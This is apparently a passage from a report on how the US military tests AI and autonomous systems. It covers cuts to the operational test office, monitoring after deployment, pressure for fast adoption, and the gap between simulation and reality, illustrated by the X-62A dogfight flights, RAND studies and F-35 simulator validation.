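The argument is careful, but it rests on reasoning about how agents work, not on trials of military agents. The researchers point out that secret programs may already have solved some of these problems, and that public documents leave out much of what testers do in practice. Commanders could also restore some of the old assumptions by limiting the agent to a fixed list of tools and wiping its memory at every change of watch, but the agent would lose the continuity that made it useful. Testers could measure how much capability is lost by running the same agent with and without the restrictions.

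### Fewer testers for faster programs

In a December 2025 report, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involve testers early, test in repeated cycles, use digital models of the product, and keep asking users for their views. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices. The policies for major weapons and for the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and new equipment, mostly did not. These two routes account for most of the Pentagon's spending on acquiring weapons.

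GAO argues that tests reveal problems that began with optimistic plans years earlier, though program managers often blame testing for delays. This fits the Patriot and Aegis cases, in which the requirements were set long before the accidents. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and did not agree with one. By August 2026 the department had addressed none of them, according to a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

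The operational test office, whose director had approved the manual on AI testing in December 2024, lost most of its staff. On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. He expected to save $300 million a year and called the eliminated functions redundant. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled, so the office lost fewer people than the order suggests.

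GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) examines what followed. The number of weapon programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found that authorized posts had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The office therefore went from about two programs per post to nearly four. This ratio is a crude measure of workload, because some posts are administrative and programs left the list for several reasons, such as completed tests and cancellations. Staff who assess the programs told GAO that some of them now covered subjects outside their expertise. They also lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months.

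GAO found that the cuts had streamlined some processes, and Military Times (2026) reports that new cyber and space units gained staff faster than most of the office. But the office closed two directorates, one of which had handled emerging technologies and would probably have done much of the work on AI. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, and its staff feared that the services could use the middle-tier route to avoid the tests that the law requires for other weapons.

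GAO reported that the cuts increased risk, but it reported no case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of them. Such a case would be hard to find, because staff described the risk as one of "undocumented" shortfalls, and an office with fewer people will document fewer shortfalls.

By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed the office's annual reports from its public website, including some that had been there for years. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to see them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said the reports were removed because foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them.

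That concern is reasonable in principle, since AI makes it much easier to combine scattered facts, but it is a weak reason to hide old reports that any adversary could have copied long ago. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the Pentagon's site on August 17 although the links had gone, and it has reposted them. The law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version. If future editions are available only to people with an access card, outside researchers will lose one of the few regular accounts of how weapons perform in realistic tests.

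### Watching systems after they enter service

Testing before fielding can't replace checks afterward, because models and conditions change. KJZZ reported that when GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects for its October 2026 report, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Four said that their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which include real-time monitoring.

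Ten projects are too few to represent the 378 the Pentagon has reported, and some were at such an early stage that their teams might not yet have planned monitoring. The six teams that had identified operational risks may also be more careful than the other four. A more worrying finding is that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete as of April 2026, according to Military Times. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and the council that shares advice among the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage, but it had done neither by October 22.

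Monitoring requires both a log of the system's outputs and someone to check a sample of them against the truth. Suppose a unit's detector normally gets 10% of cases wrong and an analyst checks 50 random cases a month, finding five errors on average. If the unit investigates whenever the analyst finds ten or more, it will have a false alarm about one month in 40. If the error rate doubles to 20%, the unit has only a 56% chance of noticing in any given month. Checking more cases would reveal the change sooner, but it would add to the workload of analysts, which the software was usually meant to reduce.

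The buying process makes testing harder. Some agencies buy AI as a service, in which the vendor supplies the outputs continuously. Unless the contract forbids it or requires notice, the vendor may replace the model without telling the agency, whose test results are then for a product it no longer uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reviewed 13 AI purchases by four agencies, made through 44 contracts and agreements, and found no requirement to collect lessons learned. Four of the purchases were by the Pentagon. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. The sample was too small and selective to show how often purchases go wrong, but the lack of a requirement affected far more than those 13 purchases.

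Incident reports would help in a similar way, since nobody has published a count of errors like the false report on the Chinese ship. To be effective, they would also have to cover mistakes that people caught in time, such as an invented sentence that an analyst deleted. A one-line entry with the tool, the task and the error would be enough to show whether the same mistake was occurring in several headquarters. Each entry would take seconds to write, but staff will write them only if they don't expect to be punished for doing so.

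### The case for speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy prioritizes fast adoption. According to GAO, it calls for an "AI first" force on a wartime footing, with new development timelines and measures of how AI affects missions. The strategy also redefines responsible AI to include using models without company usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Under a related rule, the department aims to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release.

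Hegseth explained the reasoning in a speech that month. He predicted a long race in military AI and said the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported. He had already told an audience in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Waiting years for a useful tool can also endanger soldiers. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first version, two years longer than it had found in 2019. The argument is stronger for language models, because new ones often make fewer mistakes. A headquarters that takes a year to approve each model will often be using one with faults that its developer has since reduced.

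Critics doubt that the department can control what it adopts at this pace. In September 2026, Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote that agencies had put adoption and experiments ahead of effective governance. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", since operators learn from testing what a system can and cannot do. The Pentagon similarly argued in its 2022 plan that trust in AI would speed up its adoption.

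The two sides could both be right about the 30-day rule. A headquarters might want to test a new model on one task, such as summarizing shipping manifests. If a specialist needs half an hour to check each answer, 299 trials take about 150 hours, which four people could finish in a week. A test this narrow fits easily into 30 days if the questions and correct answers are ready beforehand. Testing ten tasks would take about 1,500 hours, or more than nine specialists working full time for the month, and trying the model with ordinary staff under pressure would take more time still.

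A fast schedule needs more testers than a slow one, but the Pentagon has been cutting its test office while shortening the time available for testing. It could still meet much of its aim by releasing each model in stages. Staff who summarize routine documents could have a new model within 30 days, while analysts who write intelligence reports would wait until it had passed tests on material like theirs.

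## Why results from simulation do not always hold in the real world

Showing that a drone works 99% of the time takes 299 trials without a failure. Flying them may take weeks, but a computer can simulate them in an afternoon, then repeat them in fog, at night and against a hundred different opponents. Whether the results hold for the real drone depends on how closely the simulator matches the world, and a high score in simulation is not evidence of a close match. Engineers call the loss of performance from simulation to the real world the simulation-to-reality gap.

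### Why armed forces simulate so much

Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, needs more attempts than most real machines could withstand. A fighter jet that learned this way in the air would crash many times before it flew well. Even to control a simulated pendulum, one of the simplest tasks in robotics, Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, trained each program for 75,000 control steps, or 375 complete attempts.

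Simulation also covers situations that testers cannot stage in live trials. American test ranges lack some of the modern air defenses that the F-35 would face in a war, and no range can reproduce a whole campaign.

Chinese military authors whose writing CSET has studied say their forces lack combat data. China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Its developers can train models on simulated battles, but they have few recent records of real battles to check the simulations against.

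### Where simulators go wrong

*From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and DARPA, divides the gap between simulation and reality by the part of the machine it affects. In perception, simulated sensors may not capture real light and weather. In planning, virtual events are too predictable, so the machine becomes overconfident. In control, tires slip and air moves in ways the simulator leaves out. An error in one part also spreads to the others, since a good plan fails if it is based on inaccurate perception.

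Simplified physics is the most familiar cause. Two jets that approach each other at a combined 1,200 miles per hour cover 176 feet in a tenth of a second. If the simulator carries out each command instantly and the real jet takes a tenth of a second longer, a program that learned to pass with a narrow margin loses that margin. A simulator can also model flight well but omit other conditions that matter. One that ignored temperature would not have predicted that small attack drones would overheat in the Mojave Desert.

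Simulated sensors are often more accurate than real ones. Many simulators give the program its opponent's exact position and speed, whereas a real radar reports them late, with errors, and sometimes loses the target. A program trained in such a simulator has no reason to learn how to search for an opponent it has lost.

Simulated opponents usually follow a script, so they do only what a designer thought of. Developers can instead let a program practice against copies of itself, but then it learns to beat opponents that fight the way it does. DARPA acknowledges in *Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies* that modeling an adversary precisely is often impossible.

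A learning program makes all these errors worse because its training favors whatever earns a high score, including strategies that exploit the simulator's mistakes. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 strategies, each of which would really succeed half the time. The simulator's estimate for each one is independently off by typically 5 percentage points, too high for some and too low for others. The top strategy will usually score about 66%, because it is the one whose success rate the simulator overestimates most. Running it another million times in the same simulator would not reveal the error, because every run would repeat it.

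### From a simulated dogfight to a real F-16

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program, begun in 2019, is the best public example of a learned system moving from a simulator to an aircraft. In August 2020, AI agents competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between simulated F-16s at close range. The winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, also flying in a simulator, in all five of their fights.

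The flight physics was fairly realistic. According to *BVR Gym* (2024), the contest used JSBSim, a detailed flight simulator. But Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the agents had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. An agent that can ignore those limits can perform maneuvers that no pilot would use in a real aircraft, so the 5–0 score probably overstated how close AI was to winning a real dogfight.

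DARPA had planned to fly the agents in smaller aircraft first. It skipped that phase, saving a year or more, because it could use the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022 four developers flew their software on it, against simulated adversaries and with simulated weapons, while a safety pilot sat ready to take over. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) quotes the program manager, Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, as saying that his team met no major issues but found "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Neither he nor the announcement described these differences, which are what other developers would most need to know.

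The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. During those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). That averages nearly 5,000 lines per flight, which suggests that moving an agent from a simulator to a jet took substantial further software work. The total is a crude measure, though, because nobody has published how many of the changes corrected a mismatch with the simulator and how many added new functions.

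In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks fighting a human-flown F-16. The team began with defensive flying and moved to nose-to-nose passes only after gaining confidence in the safety of the AI agents. The jets came within 2,000 feet of each other and flew at up to 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots in the X-62A monitored the agents and could switch them off, but never had to during the dogfights.

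That record is encouraging but short. Even if no pilot had taken over on any of the 21 flights, a takeover could still be needed on as many as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. The software also changed throughout, so the early flights are weak evidence about the final version.

Hefron and Col. James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, declined to tell reporters how often the AI had won. Hefron said the purpose was to show that the Air Force could test such agents safely. Safety was a sensible first goal, but without the results, nobody outside the program can compare the 5–0 score in simulation with a score in the air. That comparison would have been a rare direct measurement of the difference between simulated and real performance.

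### What the X-62A flights left out

The aircraft continued to fly after the dogfights. On May 2, 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in it while AI was at the controls, after tests that had begun in April, according to Johns Hopkins APL, one of the developers. In September 2024 engineers used it to try automatic safety limits, as *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes. The method, a control barrier function, starts from the margin h between the aircraft and a limit, such as its height above a minimum altitude. In simplified form, the software allows a command only if

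dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a constant that the engineers choose. If α is 0.2 per second, an aircraft with 1,000 feet to spare may descend at 200 feet per second, and one with 100 feet to spare at only 20. The permitted rate shrinks to zero at the limit.

The system passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break through the limits. A person flew the aircraft, so the tests are evidence about the limits and not about an AI pilot. However, limits like these would also apply to an AI pilot, whatever it had learned in simulation. They depend on the engineers' model of how the aircraft responds, and they prevent dangerous flying but not bad tactics.

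In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an Air Force test pilot noted that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors, fly in contested environments, face non-cooperative adversaries or attempt missions other than air-to-air combat. Developers also had to accept fixed choices about what their agents observed and how they trained. In Noorani and colleagues' terms, the flights tested control thoroughly, planning to some extent, and perception hardly at all.

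Perception will matter more in the program's successor, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which will test several agents together in combat beyond visual range, where each aircraft depends on radar and on data from others. The tests will use F-16s from the ordinary fleet that engineers have converted with a kit called VENOM. The kit does not change the jet's core software, and a pilot on board can switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying one of these jets, but did not publish the number of flights or any measure of how well the agent flew. Valpiani, by then a brigadier general managing the program, said that "many hard questions remain" about how such agents would perform in war and whether people could trust them.

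### RAND on route planning and command

A dogfight is relatively easy to simulate because it involves few aircraft and well-understood physics. RAND examined tasks that are harder to simulate. Its 2024 study of mission planning used RAND's own modeling software to plan routes for aircraft entering enemy airspace. The study compared reinforcement learning with operations research, which uses mathematical optimization to find the best solution to a precisely stated problem. RAND found that reinforcement learning typically did worse.

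The AI's advantage was that it could adapt. If a missile battery appears unexpectedly, an optimizer has to solve the problem again, but a trained model can propose a new route in seconds. The researchers recommended the model as a fast first response, which operators would review and then improve with their usual methods. They also attributed some of the interest in the technique to the relative simplicity of the simulated environment. Both methods ran in that environment, so the comparison does not show which would bring more aircraft back from a real mission.

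In another RAND study, *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) considered the command of whole operations. They concluded that the data needed grows with the size of the task, and that the Pentagon may be able to supply enough only for narrow uses. A planner with ten options at each of six steps has a million possible sequences, and with twelve steps there are a trillion. The simulator has to be roughly right about any sequence the model might choose. They found published solutions to many of the separate difficulties but none that dealt with all of them, and advised starting with small problems.

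Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, explained why success at chess or video games is poor evidence of ability in military command. Game-playing programs rely on rules and pieces that never change, but in war the weather and the enemy disrupt that regularity. They recommended that the Air Force compare each test environment, feature by feature, with the command task it represents, and build new environments where the match is poor. This costs less than discovering the mismatch during an exercise.

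### Checking a simulator against live trials

Before the Pentagon relies on a simulation in operational testing, the simulation must be verified, validated and accredited. Verification checks whether the software does what its designers specified. Validation checks whether its results match the real world closely enough for a stated purpose. Accreditation is the official decision that testers may use it for that purpose. In its March 2026 annual report, DOT&E called for all three to be rigorous and continuous, and for statistical comparisons of simulated predictions with physical test results.

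Suppose a simulation predicts that an interceptor drone will hit its target 95% of the time, and a unit then gets 8 hits in 12 live trials. If the prediction is right, the chance of 8 hits or fewer is

Σ C(12, k) × 0.95ᵏ × 0.05¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 8,

which is about 0.2%. Bad luck is a poor explanation for a result that unlikely. Either the simulator is too optimistic, or the live trials took place in conditions that it did not represent, such as a stronger wind.

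Twelve trials are too few to measure the simulator's error precisely. With 8 hits, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 90%. Testers can also miss a large error with so few trials. If the true hit rate is 80%, the simulator's prediction of 95% is 15 points too high. Testers might reject that prediction only if it gave a result that low less than a 5% chance. They would then need to see 9 hits or fewer, which would happen only 44% of the time.

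Testers learn more from each flight if they measure distances and times as well as counting hits. Suppose the simulation predicts that the drone will miss the center of its target by 1 meter on average, with a typical spread of half a meter, and the 12 live flights average 1.6 meters. That difference is about four times what chance would normally produce, so it would show that the simulator is inaccurate even if all 12 flights counted as hits.

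How accurate a simulator must be depends on the decision testers are using it to make. If three versions of a drone hit 95%, 90% and 80% of their targets in simulation but 70%, 62% and 50% in the air, the simulator doesn't predict the real hit rates, but it does identify the best version. Researchers have proposed measuring this kind of agreement with a correlation coefficient between simulated and real results, but Noorani and colleagues consider attempts to quantify the gap between simulation and reality "still mostly notional".

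### The F-35 simulator

The Pentagon's attempt to validate one of its combat simulators took years longer than planned. The Joint Simulation Environment, at a naval air station in Maryland, puts F-35 pilots in simulated battles against threats that open-air ranges cannot reproduce. The F-35 program needed 64 trials in the simulator to finish initial operational testing. The department had hoped to decide on full-rate production in December 2019, but trouble with the simulator repeatedly delayed the decision, according to Navy Times' *DoD delays key F-35 tests, lowering chance of 2023 production decision* (2023).

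Breaking Defense (2023) attributed the delays to technical problems and the pandemic. Aviation Week's *U.S. Military Training Nears Leap In Simulation Capability* reports that disputes over software rights also contributed. The simulator uses a model called F-35 in a Box, which reproduces the software that runs the real aircraft's radar and other systems. This removes one possible source of error. However, the enemy's radars and missiles are still models, and the makers of the real ones are unlikely to help validate them.

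In its fiscal 2022 chapter on the aircraft, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, DOT&E warned that validation might uncover more deficiencies and delay the trials beyond August 2023. Officials did not accredit the simulator until September 1, 2023, and did so "with limitations." The program certified it as ready with 65 deficiencies still open, which affected the model of the aircraft, the simulated battlespace, and the models of enemy and friendly forces. After reviewing the workarounds, DOT&E judged that the testing would be adequate. By September 21, pilots had completed the 64 trials, consisting of 22 missions against cruise missiles, 11 other defensive missions and 31 attacks.

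Outsiders cannot tell how serious the 65 deficiencies were, because the full test report, from February 2024, is classified. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024. The Project On Government Oversight later obtained a heavily redacted copy of the report and argued in *F-35 testing report reveals problems with production decisions* that the approval had come too quickly. The testers' insistence on validation delayed the formal approval by more than four years, but production continued in the meantime, and by September 2023 manufacturers had already built 628 aircraft for the US services.

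Updates to the aircraft have since left the simulator out of date again. Test pilots first flew early versions of the next major software release in August 2022. In its fiscal 2024 chapter, DOT&E expected a matching simulator model to be accredited in fiscal 2026, but a year later the planned date had moved to fiscal 2027. The Air Force is adding a second site in Nevada with up to 12 F-35 cockpits and four for the F-22. The added cockpits will let more pilots take part, but the simulator's model of the aircraft will still need to be updated.

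The Army has had similar trouble with the network that links Patriot radars and launchers to other air defenses. Problems with the software meant to simulate realistic threats delayed the network's follow-on test, which began in June 2025. The Army's test command accredited the software, but the program could not fix all the problems. DOT&E therefore put off its judgment of the network's effectiveness until at least early 2026. It had recommended better simulation tools in each of its three previous annual reports.

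### Measuring the machine or varying the simulator

Developers have two common ways to narrow the gap between simulation and the real world. In system identification, they take measurements from the real machine and adjust the simulator to match. In domain randomization, they train the model in many versions of the simulator, each with a different weight, friction or level of noise, and hope that real conditions fall within that range.

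Rizvi and Tomar compared the two training methods on their pendulum. A second simulator stood in for the real world, with a pendulum twice as heavy and 1.5 times as long as the standard assumption. They kept this weight and length hidden from the training. They scored each method on the second pendulum, where a score closer to zero is better.

| Training method | Score on the hidden pendulum |
|---|---|
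| Standard assumptions, no measurements | −771 |
| Wide randomization that included the true values, no measurements | −749 |
| Simulator adjusted after 5 measured runs | about −420 |
| Simulator adjusted after 10 measured runs | −344 |
| Simulator adjusted after 50 measured runs | −337 |

Ten measured runs helped nearly as much as fifty, whereas randomization alone barely helped. Once the developers had measurements, randomizing widely around them made the result significantly worse, because a program that has to handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre with any particular one.

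The estimates of weight and length did not have to be very accurate. After 50 runs, their errors were still more than half as large as those in the original assumptions, yet the program performed about as well as any in the study. A simulator can be wrong about the machine and still be good enough for the task, so validation needs to specify what the simulator will be used for.

The experiment favored measurement because the hidden pendulum obeyed the same equations as the training simulator, and only its weight and length were unknown. Real machines are subject to worn gears, delays and gusts, which adjusting those two values cannot reproduce. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful there, and two earlier studies they cite suggest the same. When they made the mismatch larger and allowed no measurements, randomization helped significantly.

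An armed force could measure some of the conditions it simulates and vary others in training. Engineers can weigh their own drone, time its motors and record how its battery behaves in heat. They cannot take measurements from an enemy's jammer, so they have more reason to vary the simulated jamming.

### Learning from rough simulations

DARPA is testing whether several crude simulators can prepare a machine better than one realistic simulator, in a program called TIAMAT that it announced in 2023. Training in realistic simulators can take months or years, and the machine may still fail in an unfamiliar place, for example when a drone moves from a dense city to a coast. Noorani and colleagues argue that the usual remedies, including randomization, assume that the gap between simulation and reality is small. They also note that the Air Force plans its missions in a 24-hour cycle, which leaves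 no time for long retraining.

Crude simulators run fast and differ from one another, so a model cannot succeed in all of them by memorizing the quirks of one. They do share the meanings of things. Doors, for example, look different from building to building but all let people in. Noorani and colleagues call such shared concepts semantic anchors, and DARPA gives rules of engagement as a military example. An earlier study of robot navigation, which both papers cite, provides some evidence for the idea. It found that a less detailed simulator gave better results on the real robot.

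The plan has two 18-month phases. In the first, teams work only in simulation, where they have an hour to explore unfamiliar virtual places before their software receives a new task. In the second, they load their software onto a four-legged robot at an undisclosed site and have eight hours to practice. A separate competition uses autonomous racing cars to test precise control at high speed.

These are fair tests of fast adaptation, and the time limits make it hard to pass off slow retraining as fast adaptation. The 2025 paper states aims but reports no results. Its search tasks also have no opponent who tries to mislead the robot, although DARPA lists unpredictable adversaries among the reasons military systems are harder to simulate than warehouse robots.

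### Synthetic images

As with simulators, results from synthetic training data may not hold in the real world. Software can draw a truck from any angle, in snow or at dusk, and label each picture correctly at almost no cost. This would help when something new appears, such as the tanks without turrets that Maven had trouble recognizing in Ukraine, because artists could produce thousands of examples within days of seeing the first one.

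Simulated images have patterns that real images lack, such as edges that are too sharp or snow that always falls evenly. A detector may learn these patterns, just as the radar models in an earlier section learned to recognize vehicles from the ground around them. The earlier network-defense experiment used newly labeled real records as well as generated data, so it does not show what generated data can do alone.

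The developer can find out whether synthetic images help by training the detector with and without them, then testing both versions on real pictures left out of training. If the synthetic images raise the score on real ones, it doesn't matter whether they look convincing to a person. A test on more synthetic images would only show that the detector has learned the style of the artists who made them.

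### Combining live and virtual tests

The X-62A's first AI flights used a real aircraft with simulated enemies and weapons, so the team could test the software in real flight without risking a collision. The F-35's testers flew what they could on open ranges and used the simulator for threats that the ranges lacked. The Army's air-defense test combines simulated attacks on real equipment with live aircraft and a missile firing.

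Testers can also use live trials to correct a simulated average. Suppose a simulator predicts 91% success across all the conditions a unit expects. The unit picks 40 of those conditions at random, flies a live trial in each, and runs the simulator in the same 40. The simulator predicts 35 successes and the live trials produce 32, and the two disagree in only three cases. The simulator therefore overestimates success by about 7.5 points, and the corrected estimate is 83.5%.

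The margin of error on that estimate is about 8 points, compared with 12 for the live trials alone. The unit would need about 90 live trials to reach the same precision without the simulator. The simulator helps because its results closely matched the live results in individual trials. If the two had often differed on which trials failed, the simulator might not have improved the precision at all.

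The method also requires the live trials to be a fair sample of the conditions that matter. A unit can run trials in different weather and terrain but not in a war, so for conditions that only a war would bring, the correction assumes that the simulator's error is the same as in the trials.

### Keeping the simulator up to date

Live results are most useful if they go back into the simulator. GAO recommends this when it urges programs to maintain digital models of their products, and TIAMAT plans to do it automatically by using a robot's experience to refine the rough simulations that trained it.

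If engineers adjust the interceptor simulation until it reproduces the 8 hits in 12 live trials, the match is not evidence that the simulation is accurate, because they adjusted it to match. They need new trials to validate the adjusted version, preferably in conditions that differ from those of the first 12. A program with a budget for only one set of live trials can use them to correct its simulation or to validate it, but not both.

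An enemy also changes for reasons unrelated to the simulator. Germany's fortiss institute noted in its August 2026 paper on military software that simulation methods from car-making and other civilian industries still need validation in adversarial conditions. Sofia and colleagues propose starting adversarial tests in 2026 and 2027 and trying the whole process with real operators by 2030. A car maker can measure the same roads for years, but a jammer that military engineers measured last spring may have new software by the autumn.
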